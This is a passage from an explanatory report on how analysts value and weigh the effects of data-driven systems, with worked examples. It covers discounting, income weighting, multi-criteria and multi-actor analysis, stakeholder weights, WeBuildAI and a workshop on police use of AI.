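| Digital information for buying a home | £14.1bn | £0.5bn |
| Online grocery shopping | £7.2bn | £0 |
| Digital trade finance | £3.6bn | £0.7bn |
| Greener home improvements | £0.7bn | £0.4bn |
| Reports on small firms' electricity emissions | £0.7bn | £0.4bn |

The researchers identified who would share data with whom, interviewed 63 specialists and surveyed 100 consumers. They estimated each benefit and cost, and discounted future amounts by 3.5% a year, so £100 in 15 years counts as about £60 today.

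They also graded the evidence behind each assumption. They kept the full value of assumptions drawn from directly relevant experience, reduced those that relied mainly on consumer surveys by 25%, and reduced those that relied on expert speculation by 40%. They gave assumptions with weaker evidence a wider range of possible values. A computer then drew a value for each uncertain assumption and calculated the result, repeating both steps 1,000 times.

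These simulations handle uncertainty more carefully than a single forecast would, but they cover only the ranges the researchers chose. The results depend most on how many people would use the services. If half of 100 respondents say they would, the true share could be from about 40% to 60%, even if everyone does as they say.

The last column of the table is the counterfactual, the benefit that would arise under existing plans. It totals £2 billion, so the new rules would add about £24.3 billion. The comparison predates the government's announcement of a separate reform of home buying. If that reform brings some of the same benefits, the largest entry in the table overstates what a smart data scheme would add.

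The PSC also estimates that complete schemes in the four sectors could be worth £71.2 billion. To get this figure, the researchers classed each modelled use as small, medium or large, corresponding to 7.5%, 22.5% or 50% of its scheme's total value. They chose the classes using open banking data, lists of other possible uses and their own judgement. Almost £45 billion of the total therefore comes from uses they did not model.

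Government bodies and the companies that hold the data would bear much of the initial cost, while the benefits would be spread among consumers and the wider economy.

### Effects that resist pricing

Before estimating what an externality is worth, analysts need to establish whether any method can value it. In 2021, the British government hired the consultancy Belmana under a £35,500 contract to identify the externalities of data use and then assess which methods could value them (Contracts Finder, 2021). Vaze and colleagues did this mainly by reviewing existing research, supported by interviews with experts.

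An effect is easiest to price when people can count it in units and already trade it against money. Commuters, for example, regularly trade travel time against money when they choose between a slow, cheap route and a fast, expensive one. Trust, autonomy and the health of institutions are harder to price because they lack one or both of these features.

Suppose a hospital shares patient records with a company, and some patients stop telling their doctors about drug use. A damage function could put a price on the missed diagnoses if researchers could count them. It would still leave out the unease of patients who keep telling their doctors. Trust may also survive several scandals and then collapse after the next one, so researchers can't calculate the total harm by multiplying the number of scandals by a fixed cost.

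Autonomy is harder to value in money because willingness to pay takes people's wants as given. If an app has trained someone to check it every few minutes, she may demand a high price to give it up, and a survey would count her dependence as a benefit. Other people refuse to name any price because they think their freedom to decide should not be for sale. Researchers often exclude these answers as protests, which leaves the people who object most out of the estimate.

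Damage to institutions is hard to price because it affects everyone at once. A voter who is asked what she would pay to protect elections from disinformation might answer zero, since her payment alone would make no difference. She might also name a large sum because she cares about other voters, and adding up everyone's answers could then count the same benefit several times. People who will vote in 30 years' time cannot answer.

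Leaving an effect out of the total gives it a value of zero. This makes the total too favourable if most of the missing effects are harmful, and not favourable enough if most are beneficial. The estimate for British public sector data leaves out both the loss of privacy and trust and the gains from opening closed datasets, and there is no reason to expect these omissions to cancel out.

Omissions also distort choices between projects. Suppose one system brings £10 million of benefits and causes £4 million of pollution damage, while another brings £9 million of benefits and puts a whole town under surveillance. If only pollution has a price, the second system appears to have the larger net benefit, £9 million against £6 million, because its harm is harder to measure and has been left out.

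Analysts can avoid inventing a price for a harm by calculating how large it would have to be to change the decision. If sharing the health records of 4 million patients brings a net benefit of £20 million a year before counting lost privacy and trust, the break-even point is £5 a year for each patient. Judging whether the average loss is worse than losing £5 a year may be easier for officials than pricing it exactly. However, the average is the same whether every patient loses £5 or 20 patients each suffer a harm worth £1 million.

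## Adding up gains and losses across rich and poor

Once analysts have valued a system's effects in money, cost-benefit analysis adds every gain, subtracts every loss and favours a project if the total is positive. That total can change from positive to negative depending on how analysts treat future effects, differences in income and harms that may never happen.

### Effects in different years

People generally prefer to receive benefits sooner, so analysts discount later effects:

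present value = net benefit in year t / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate. Suppose a council pays £1 million now for software that saves it £250,000 a year for the next five years. At a rate of 3%, the last year's saving counts as £216,000 and all five together as £1.145 million. The project's net present value, which is its discounted benefits minus its discounted costs, is therefore £145,000, whereas simple addition would give £250,000.

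Britain's standard rate was 3.5% until the autumn of 2026. Freeman and Groom (2026), who reviewed it for HM Treasury, the finance ministry, explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* that it came from the formula

r = δ + μg + L

Here δ is 0.5% for impatience, g is the expected growth in consumption per person (2% a year) and L is 1% for the risk of catastrophe. μ measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer, and the Treasury set it at 1. Freeman and Groom recommended a rate of 3%, which the government has adopted, according to the University of York (2026). At that rate, £1 million of harm from a leaked genome in 30 years' time counts as £412,000 today, compared with £356,000 under the previous rate.

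Officials often also report the benefit-cost ratio, which is discounted benefits divided by discounted costs. Externalities make this ratio easy to manipulate. If a system brings £10 million of benefits, costs £4 million to run and does £4 million of harm to third parties, the ratio is 1.25 if officials add the harm to costs and 1.5 if they subtract it from benefits. The net present value is £2 million either way.

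### Could the winners compensate the losers?

A positive total means that the winners gain more than the losers lose. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks argued in 1939 that this can justify a change even though some people lose. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, in its usual form, if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually compensate them.

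Suppose a city installs traffic lights that use phone location data to speed up commuting. Each of 10,000 households with an income of £60,000 gains time worth £100 a year. The faster route passes 2,000 households with an income of £15,000, and each loses £250 a year through noise and dirty air. The gains are £1 million and the losses £500,000, so the unweighted net gain is £500,000. If each winning household paid £50, the losing households could be fully compensated and each winner would still be £50 ahead. The scheme passes the compensation test even if nobody pays, because the test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers.

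The best defence of the test is that governments make many decisions, and people who lose from one will probably gain from others. Suppose each policy gives £10 to a randomly chosen 60% of people and takes £10 from the rest. After 100 policies, the average person is £200 better off, and fewer than 2% of people are worse off than at the start. Compensating every loser each time would cost a lot to administer and achieve little.

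The defence fails if the same people keep losing. If the same 40% lost every time, each of them would be £1,000 worse off after 100 policies. Even a modest bias matters. If a quarter of the population had a 45% chance of gaining from each policy and everyone else had a 65% chance, the total gain would be the same as before, but about four in five people in that quarter would end up worse off.

Data-driven systems can easily cause repeated losses for the same households, because several organisations may rely on the same records. A family with an error in its credit file can miss out on a loan and then a tenancy. An appraisal of one project cannot show whether losses even out. Researchers would have to follow the same households through many decisions.

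### Weighting money by income

The plain sum counts a pound equally whoever gains or loses it. But £250 usually matters more to a household on £15,000 than to one on £60,000, and a distributional weight adjusts for this:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^e

The reference is usually the national median income, and e measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. If e is 0, every pound counts the same. If e is 1, losing a given percentage of income is equally bad for everyone, so losing £150 on an income of £15,000 is as bad as losing £600 on £60,000. Higher values give still more weight to poorer people.

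With a reference income of £30,000 and e = 1.3, the commuters' weight is 0.41 and the residents' is 2.46. The £1 million gain counts as £406,000 and the £500,000 loss as £1,231,000, so the weighted sum is about −£825,000. Each pound in these weighted figures represents the value of a pound to a household with an income of £30,000.

| e | Weight at £60,000 | Weight at £15,000 | Total for the traffic lights |
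|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +£500,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | £0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −£500,000 |
| 1.3 | 0.41 | 2.46 | −£825,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 2.83 | −£1,061,000 |

Freeman and Groom consider values of e from 1 to 1.5 plausible for Britain. The total is negative throughout that range, so the exact value does not affect the conclusion here.

With these weights, transfers between people with different incomes no longer cancel out as they do in a plain sum. If a council wrongly keeps £1,000 from a family on £15,000 and taxpayers on £30,000 gain the same amount, the weighted result is a loss of £1,462. Effects that work only through prices can therefore matter too, if they move money between rich and poor.

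A fixed weight is accurate only for small changes, because a person who loses a lot of money becomes poorer along the way and each further pound matters more. For a large loss, the formula (when e is not 1) becomes

weighted loss = R / (e − 1) × [(R / income after)^(e − 1) − (R / income before)^(e − 1)]

where R is the reference income. For a loss of £250 on an income of £15,000, this differs from the simple method by only about 1%. But if an automated decision cuts a household's income from £15,000 to £7,500, the simple method gives a weighted loss of about £18,500 and the full formula gives £28,500. An analyst who uses fixed weights will therefore understate concentrated losses of income.

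### Official practice in Britain and the United States

British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (February 2026) when they propose significant public spending. It allows analysts to weight effects by income, using the formula above with e = 1.3. They must first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, and must show the weighted and unweighted totals side by side. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the fact that this edition encourages weighting more strongly than earlier ones did. Freeman and Groom have since recommended lowering e to 1.25, which would change the traffic-light total only slightly, to −£769,000.

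The Green Book calculates one weight from the median income of each affected group, which can give too little weight to the group's poorest members. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of households on £10,000, £30,000 and £50,000. Its median is £30,000, so its weight is 1, but weighting each household separately gives an average of 1.9. If a system harms all the households equally, the Green Book's method counts little more than half of the harm that household-level weights would count.

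The total is also only part of the decision. HM Treasury tells departments to consider effects without a money value, and forbids them to reject a project just because its benefit-cost ratio is below some threshold. Appraisals normally count only effects on UK residents, so they leave out a British system's effects on people abroad.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues Circular A-4, which tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations. Its November 2023 revision let agencies use income weights, with essentially the British formula and an e of 1.4. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. That year the Food and Drug Administration carried out the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to the Washington Center for Equitable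 Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025).

In early 2025, an executive order revoked the short-lived revision and reinstated the 2003 version, as the economist Kenkel describes. Objections to the revision came from specialists as well as from the new administration. Kenkel had told OMB that its draft departed from standard efficiency-based analysis, and *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) finds that most of the experts who reviewed the draft thought its changes on distribution ill-advised.

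### Should analysts use weights?

The main argument for weights is that money is a poor measure of how much an effect matters. Residents of a poor street may put a low price on quiet because they need the money for food. Leaving out weights is also a value judgement, because it amounts to setting e at 0.

Discounting provides another argument. The μg term in the British formula reduces the value of future benefits because future people will probably be richer. A government that uses this term already accepts that a pound matters less to a richer person, and it is inconsistent to apply this to people in 2056 but not to rich and poor people today. Freeman and Groom recommend a value of 1.25 for both μ and e.

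Opponents reply that taxes and benefits are a better way to redistribute. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the standard case in 1994. Suppose a regulation costs rich people £1.50 for every £1 it gives to poor people. It wastes 50p, and also weakens the incentive to earn more, because people who become richer go from gaining to losing under the regulation. An income tax that moves the same amount from rich to poor weakens that incentive too, but it does not waste the extra 50p. The government could therefore make both groups better off by dropping the regulation and adjusting taxes.

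In the traffic example, this argument favours installing the lights and compensating the residents. Even if a fifth of the money went on administration, charging each commuting household £62.50 would cover the residents' losses and still leave each commuting household £37.50 better off. The weighted total would then be about +£152,000, compared with zero if the lights were rejected.

But this works only if someone actually pays. A city's traffic department usually cannot set income tax, and a national government is unlikely to adjust it after every local project. Income tax also treats a poor household beside the busy road the same as an equally poor one across town, so compensating the people who were harmed requires a separate scheme. Kaplow and Shavell's argument is therefore strong against using regulations to help poor people in general, but weaker against counting a specific harm that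 nobody will compensate. If the weighted total is negative, officials should first look for a less harmful design or a way to compensate the losers.

Weights can also make worthwhile protection fail a cost-benefit test. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* warns of substantial inefficiency when agencies apply them to property losses. Suppose a fraud detector costs £50 and prevents a £100 loss for a household on £60,000. If a household on £30,000 pays for it, the weighted benefit is £41, less than the £50 cost, and the detector fails. If the richer household pays, the weighted cost falls to £20 and the detector passes. An analyst therefore has to know who pays as well as who benefits.

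Risks of death raise a harder problem, because the result depends on how the analyst valued them in the first place. Compare a person on £60,000 with one on £15,000:

| Money value of avoiding a risk of death | Weights | Whose safety counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to income | None | The richer person's, 4 times as much |
| The same for everyone | None | Neither |
| Proportional to income | e = 1.3 | The poorer person's, 1.5 times as much |
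| The same for everyone | e = 1.3 | The poorer person's, 6 times as much |

Muller used the method in the second row for deaths from data centre pollution. Adding income weights to it would correct for income twice. Weights protect people equally only if the money value of safety rises with income at exactly the rate at which the weight falls. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* argues that the evidence does not support this assumption, so the American weights would have protected people unequally. Analysts can avoid the problem by valuing everyone's safety equally and weighting only monetary gains and losses.

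Weights also require data on the incomes of the people affected, which the operator of a traffic system may not have and which residents may not want it to collect. Income is only one part of disadvantage. Two people on £15,000 get the same weight even if one is too ill to move away from the noise.

### When the effects are uncertain

The residents' loss of £250 is an estimate, so a careful appraisal would give a range, perhaps £150 to £400. HM Treasury also requires analysts to calculate the break-even point, which it calls a switching value. The traffic light scheme breaks even at a loss of £500 per household without weights, and at £82 with weights at e = 1.3. The whole range lies between these figures, so the scheme passes without weights and fails with them wherever in the range the true loss lies. Better measurements of noise would not settle the disagreement.

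A range around the most likely outcome can miss a rare disaster. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of bringing £1 million of benefits and a 5% chance of causing £10 million of harm. The most likely result is a gain of £1 million, but the expected value, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, is only £450,000. It falls to zero when the probability of disaster is about 9%. If expert estimates of that probability run from 2% to 20%, officials cannot tell from this calculation whether the system is worthwhile, and they should know that before they approve it.

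Forecasts also tend to be too favourable, so HM Treasury requires analysts to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates, preferably by the average error in similar past projects.

When a decision cannot be undone, a positive expected value is not enough to justify acting now. Suppose a hospital could publish anonymised patient records that would bring £10 million of benefits. There is a 20% chance that someone could identify the patients, in which case the benefits would disappear and the harm would be £30 million. Publishing now has an expected value of £2 million:

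0.8 × £10 million − 0.2 × £30 million = £2 million

Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the records are safe, and that the delay would reduce the benefits to £9 million in present value. The hospital would publish the records only if the test showed they were safe, so the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × £9 million, or £7.2 million, minus the cost of the test. Before that cost, waiting is worth £5.2 million more than publishing at once, because it lets the hospital avoid the harm.

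The advantage of waiting depends on the harm being irreversible. If the hospital instead gave researchers access through a secure server that it could shut down, a problem might cost only £1 million. Starting at once would then be worth £7.8 million, more than waiting. Delay also harms people, such as patients whom the research would have helped that year, and it achieves nothing if no new information arrives. If the information can come only from use, a small trial that the hospital can stop is better than waiting or full release.

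HM Treasury recommends this kind of analysis for projects that are hard to reverse, but cautions that the probabilities can make the results look more precise than they are. Break-even analysis reduces this problem because the hospital does not need an exact probability. Publishing the records has a positive expected value if the chance of identification is below 25%. Leaving aside the cost of the test, however, publishing at once is better than testing first only if that chance is below about 3%. A risk anywhere between 5% and 20% is therefore a reason to test first.

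## Giving weights to stakeholders and criteria

Some effects, such as the distress of a family whose benefit payments stop by mistake, have no agreed price. Officials can use multi-criteria analysis to compare options on such effects without converting them into money. They score each option on several criteria, weight each criterion and add up the weighted scores. When the affected groups disagree about the weights, officials also have to decide how much weight to give each group.

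### Scoring the options and adding up the scores

Two British guides describe much the same procedure: the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) and the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024).

1. Choose criteria that describe what people want, not how to achieve it. "More training capacity" is a suitable criterion, but "more trainers" is only one way of getting it.
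2. Score each option on each criterion, usually from 0 to 100.
3. Give each criterion a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Multiply each score by its weight and add the results.
5. Change the scores and weights to see whether the ranking changes.

Suppose a council is choosing how to check benefit claims. Option A is fully automated, and in option B a person reviews each decision. The staff who operate the system care mostly about speed, and claimants care mostly about avoiding wrongful decisions.

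| | Speed | Avoiding wrongful decisions | Operators' total | Claimants' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 90 | 30 | 72 | 42 |
| Option B | 50 | 80 | 59 | 74 |
| Operators' weights | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| Claimants' weights | 0.2 | 0.8 | | |

Operators prefer A by 13 points and claimants prefer B by 32. If operators receive a share g of the group weight and claimants receive the rest, then

A's lead over B = 13g − 32(1 − g)

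This is positive only if g is above 32/45, so A wins only if operators receive more than about 71% of the weight.

That threshold assumes that a point on the operators' scale means as much as a point on the claimants' scale, and the method provides no way to check this. If the council instead gave each group's favourite option 100 and the other option 0, A would need only 50%, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

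Adding the scores also lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad result on another. The council can limit this by setting a minimum score for a criterion. For example, a minimum of 40 for avoiding wrongful decisions would rule out option A, whatever the weights.

### Weighting the difference between options

Weights are misleading when they come from asking people how important a criterion is. The UK government's guide gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, it should have little influence on their choice.

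In swing weighting, participants compare the differences between the worst and best options on each criterion. They give 100 to the difference that matters most, then rate the others against it. If avoiding wrongful decisions gets 100 and speed gets 50, the weights are 0.67 and 0.33.

Without this step, a trivial difference can decide the result. Suppose A wrongly stopped 52 payments in every 10,000 and B stopped 50. On a scale from the worse option to the better one, A would score 0 and B 100. If wrongly stopped payments had a weight of 0.8, this difference of two payments would outweigh any advantage A had in speed.

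HM Treasury accepts swing weighting for narrowing a long list of options but advises against simple "weighting and scoring". Departments must then use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the remaining options.

Even when weights are chosen carefully, a modest change to them can reverse the result. In the UK government's worked example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The reversal also depends on C scoring 80 on the first criterion. An earlier table in the same guide gives C a score of 40, and with that score A wins under both sets of weights.

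### Pairwise comparison and rank reversal

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights from pairwise comparisons. People say how many times more important one criterion is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9.

Suppose a claimant says that avoiding wrongful decisions is twice as important as getting an explanation and four times as important as speed, and that an explanation is twice as important as speed. These answers are consistent and give weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. If she instead says that an explanation is four times as important as speed, her answers are inconsistent. With three criteria, the method multiplies each criterion's comparisons, takes the cube root and divides each root by the sum of the roots, which gives 55%, 34% and 11%.

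She rated each of the other two criteria four times as important as speed, but the weights make one five times as important and the other three times. Bana e Costa and Vansnick criticise AHP for failing to preserve the order of people's preferences in this kind of calculation. According to the Government Analysis Function, the standard version of AHP also does not support swing weighting.

The best-known fault is rank reversal, in which a change that should not matter alters the order of the options. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) traces the discovery to Belton and Gear, who found in 1983 that adding a copy of one option could reverse the order of others. The usual form of AHP divides each option's score on a criterion by the total for all the options. The table shows the effect on the council's two options if speed has a weight of 0.6 and a supplier offers a second system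 identical to B.

| Options | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.495 | 0.505 | B |
| A, B and a copy of B | 0.347 | 0.326 | A |

The copy scores well on avoiding wrongful decisions, so it reduces the value of B's advantage there by 42%, but the value of A's advantage in speed by only 26%. On fixed scales from 0 to 100, A would score 66 and B 62 with or without the copy.

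Saaty holds in *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes* that adding an option should not change the order of the others unless it brings in new criteria or changes people's judgments. A copy of B need not do either. *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) shows that rank reversal also occurs outside AHP, in simple weighted sums and in the Borda rule, a voting method that gives options points for their position in each person's ranking.

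### Counting one effect twice

If the council gives operators and claimants equal weight, B wins by 66.5 to 57. Suppose someone then adds "staff hours saved" as a third criterion. The hours saved follow directly from speed, so each option scores the same on both criteria, and the council gives the new criterion the same weight as speed. After it rescales the weights to total 1, A wins by 67 to 61.

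To avoid double counting, the UK government's guide warns against using criteria where performance on one directly affects performance on another. Correlation between scores alone is not enough reason to remove a criterion. The Government Analysis Function also warns against counting a benefit twice by including it in both the money total and the criteria.

A weighted sum also fails when the importance of one criterion depends on another. A claimant may say that speed matters a lot if payments stop during the check but hardly at all if they continue. The council could solve this by replacing speed with "days without money".

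### Keeping each group's ranking separate

In *The multi-actor, multi-criteria analysis (MAMCA)*, a paper about contested transport projects, Macharis and Januarius describe seven steps, which include identifying the stakeholders and letting each choose its own objectives and weights. Multi-actor analysis produces one ranking per group, which shows the disagreements between groups before anyone decides how to resolve them.

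te Boveldt (2023), in *Multi-Actor Multi-Criteria Analysis*, gives an example from Brussels, where transport operators, charities, citizens and authorities assessed solutions to mobility problems. The researchers there could also use an ordinary multi-criteria analysis. According to the Looper project's *Evaluation* page, the ordinary version shows how sustainable each idea is, and the multi-actor version shows how much support it has.

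*Adopting multiactor multicriteria analysis for the evaluation of energy scenarios* uses four ways of supplying electricity to a German village to illustrate how separate rankings can help people find a compromise. For claims, the council might design an option C that approves straightforward ones automatically and sends every suspicious one to a person. If C scores 80 on speed and 75 on avoiding wrongful decisions, operators' weights give it 78.5 overall and claimants' weights give it 76. Both groups prefer it to their previous favourite, so the council does not need group weights.

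If no such option exists, a facilitator can look for the smallest change in weights that would produce agreement, using a method from *Collaborative decision making in sustainable mobility*. Operators would switch to B if their weight on speed fell from 0.7 to just under 0.56. Claimants would switch to A only if theirs rose from 0.2 to above 0.56, so agreement on B requires a smaller change. The calculation does not show whether the operators are willing to make it.

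A single ranking for each group can also hide disagreement within the group. *The Multi-Actor Multi-Criteria Analysis (MAMCA) for Mass-Participation Decision Making* (Huang, Mommens and colleagues) extends the method so that many people in each group can take part. In the council's case, this might reveal that claimants with savings care less about speed than those without.

### How much should each group count?

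In the standard British procedure, only the preferences of chosen "decision stakeholders" count. The Government Analysis Function says it is often appropriate to limit weighting to people with a strategic view of the problem. In the council's case, that could exclude every claimant, and A would then win with 100% of the weight.

Suppose the choice affects 20 operators, 9,000 taxpayers who share the operators' priorities, and 1,000 claimants. A still needs about 71% of the weight to win.

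| Basis for the weights | Share for operators and taxpayers | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each group | 67% | B |
| Headcount | 90% | A |
| Amount at stake | 12% | B |
| Vulnerability | 40% | B |
| Power | 95% | A |

*The stakes are £1,000 for each operator, £5 for each taxpayer and £500 for each claimant. The vulnerability row starts from equal groups and triples the claimants' weight. The power row assumes that claimants have 5% of the influence.*

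Equal weight protects small groups, but the result depends on who draws up the list, and a group left off it gets no weight. If the council adds the software supplier as a fourth group and the supplier shares the operators' priorities, their side gets 75% of the weight and A wins.

Weighting stakeholder groups by headcount treats people equally and can include people who are absent, provided someone counts them and finds out what they want. But a small group has little influence even if it has the most to lose.

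Weighting stakeholders by how much they have at stake gives a small group more influence when a decision affects it heavily. Officials can also estimate the stakes of people who never attend a meeting. However, participants have a reason to exaggerate their stakes, and measuring stakes in money gives rich people more weight unless officials adjust for income.

Weighting stakeholders by vulnerability counts people more if they would find it hard to recover from a loss. Young's *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* goes further and argues that governments and technology companies should follow the lead of affected communities. Somebody has to decide who is vulnerable, and people who are absent depend on a spokesperson who may not share their views. If officials weight by both stake and vulnerability, they may count poverty twice.

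Power is a poor basis for weights, though it often determines them. In their 1997 theory of stakeholder salience, the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers pay most attention to people who have power and a legitimate, urgent claim. A claimant facing eviction has such a claim but needs a powerful ally to be heard. The theory describes whom managers notice, so using it to set weights would turn existing neglect into policy, and absent stakeholders would usually get no weight.

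*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) raises another possibility, which is to weight people by what they contributed to building a system. Third parties, who by definition had no part in building it, would again get no weight.

None of these bases for weighting is right for every decision. The amount at stake is the most defensible starting point because it reflects how the decision affects people, but officials should also report whether another basis would change the result, as it would in this example.

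### When an average leaves a minority with nothing

Weighting stakeholders by headcount causes a further problem when a system applies the same rule to thousands of decisions. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study systems that rank items by a weighted score. Suppose 60% of people want a food bank to favour large charities and 40% want it to favour small ones. Averaging their preferences gives a weight of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in favour of large charities. If size is the only criterion, even this small weight ranks the charities exactly as the majority wants every time.

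Baharav and colleagues call a rule proportional if a group with 40% of the people agrees, on average, with at least 40% of the choices it makes between two items. They propose treating each person's weights as a direction and choosing the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. The two groups here point in opposite directions, 180° apart, and the compromise lies 72° from the majority and 108° from the minority. If items vary equally in all directions,

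share of choices on which two rules agree = 1 − angle / 180°

The majority therefore agrees with 60% of the choices and the minority with 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the method gives every group at least its proportional share.

However, the compromise can give weight to something neither group cares about. If charities also differ in distance and both groups are indifferent to it, the new rule gives distance three times as much weight as size, and arbitrarily favours either near or distant charities. The guarantee is also weak for small groups. A group with 5% of the people is guaranteed to agree with only 5% of the choices, while it would agree with 50% if they were made by tossing a coin.

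### WeBuildAI: letting people vote through models

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to put stakeholders' weights into a working algorithm. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that matches surplus food with organisations that can distribute it. Its staff often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

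The researchers recruited 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteer drivers and six donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, given factors such as travel time and local poverty. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten preferred the model estimated from their answers and five preferred their own rules.

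The way stakeholders were asked about their priorities affected their answers. One staff member favoured organisations in poor areas when she wrote rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared individual cases. She chose the model based on her comparisons because it better matched what she thought mattered in practice.

For each donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. All but one participant thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. They gave staff the largest share mainly because staff ran the service and knew most about it. There were only three staff, so each had about 15% of the votes, compared with 3% for each person from a recipient organisation.

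Lee and colleagues then simulated the algorithm's decisions on 1,760 past donations.

| | Staff decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of recipients | 5% | 20% |
| Median local poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly without making journeys longer. But a simulation cannot show whether volunteers would have accepted these trips, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the group weights. Choosing recipients at random would have reduced inequality further, to 32.

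The weights may have made little difference in this case. Baharav and colleagues reanalysed models from 19 participants and found that the participants' views were similar enough that five ways of combining them gave nearly the same result. Averaging became less proportional than the researchers' own method only after they reduced the data to the two factors that produced the most disagreement.

The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that they generally knew nothing about the matching process and that the charity did not have their contact details, so staff from recipient organisations represented them. Their unfamiliarity with the process is a reason not to ask them about logistics, but they could still have said what food they needed and when.

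The Borda rule also brings back the problem of copies. Suppose three people prefer charity A to charity B and two prefer B. A wins by three points to two. If a near-copy of B joins the list and everyone ranks it just below B, B wins by seven points to six.

### What people decided about AI in policing

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop in Britain with 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics. Six mixed groups, reshuffled at midday, discussed 13 uses of AI, with an explicit focus on racial bias. On worksheets, they rated each use green (few checks needed), amber (only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy), and gave reasons, acceptable uses and monitoring requirements.

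The researchers collected 76 worksheets and scored green ratings as 1, amber as 3 and red as 5. Some groups did not rate every use.

| Use of AI | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | 3 amber | 3.0 |
| Transcribing or translating calls, statements and interviews | 1 green, 3 amber, 1 red | 3.0 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 3 amber, 2 red | 3.8 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 2 amber, 3 red | 4.2 |
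| Predicting who will reoffend | 4 red | 5.0 |

Jorgensen and colleagues report that participants rejected three uses outright, but only the prediction of reoffending received red from every group that rated it. Groups disagreed more about transcription than about facial recognition, although both had an average rating of 3.0. Ratings for transcription ranged from green to red, while every group that rated facial recognition chose amber.

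Participants objected to predicting reoffending on principle. They thought that bias in the data was unavoidable, doubted that a prediction would prevent crime, and suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or work. They could not have expressed this objection by giving weights to accuracy or fairness, because they wanted a different kind of system. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* similarly criticizes algorithms that assign students to schools, arguing that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice.

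For facial recognition, the conditions participants set mattered more than the average score of 3.0, because a police force can use a condition about bias, but not a score, to decide when to stop. Participants wanted police to use the technology only against seriously harmful crime, to check both the software and the watchlist for bias, and to publish the results. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of facial recognition because a study had found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people.

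Most community representatives came through networks connected with a police plan on racial equality, so the ratings exclude people who refuse to work with the police. All the groups discussed the uses in the same order, so tiredness or earlier discussions may have affected later ratings. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that citing the study as evidence of community support for a technology would misuse it.

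### Weights, conditions and refusals

The output of a deliberation depends heavily on what the organisers ask for. Lee and colleagues asked how much influence each group should have and got percentages. The policing worksheet had a box for refusal and space for conditions, but no question about weights. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for allocating a public budget, citizens weight areas of impact and each area gets a matching share of the money. These studies show that groups can produce weights, conditions or refusals, but none put different questions to similar groups to compare the answers.

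Weights suit choices between acceptable options, such as which charity gets a van full of bread, but are less suitable when some people think an option should not exist. The council should therefore first ask claimants whether they would refuse either system, and under what conditions they would accept one they would otherwise refuse. If they would accept automated checks only when payments continue until a person has reviewed the case, the council can redesign option A to meet that condition and rescore it before asking anyone for weights.

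## Small benefits to many against large harms to a few

Suppose a fraud-detection system for online payments saves ten million customers £3 each, or £30 million in total. It also wrongly freezes the accounts of 1,000 self-employed people, who each lose £20,000 of income, or £20 million in total. The net gain is £10 million. Many people would still object that nobody should lose most of a year's income so that others can save £3 each. Philosophers disagree about whether that objection is sound.

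The table shows what the main positions imply if everyone involved would otherwise have an income of £30,000 this year.

| Method | Verdict on the system | Gain per customer needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Add up money | Accept | More than £2 |
| Add up well-being | Reject | More than about £3.30 |
| Add up well-being, with extra priority for the worse off | Reject | More than about £6 |
| Add up only claims large enough to compete with a £20,000 loss | Reject | Perhaps hundreds or thousands of pounds |
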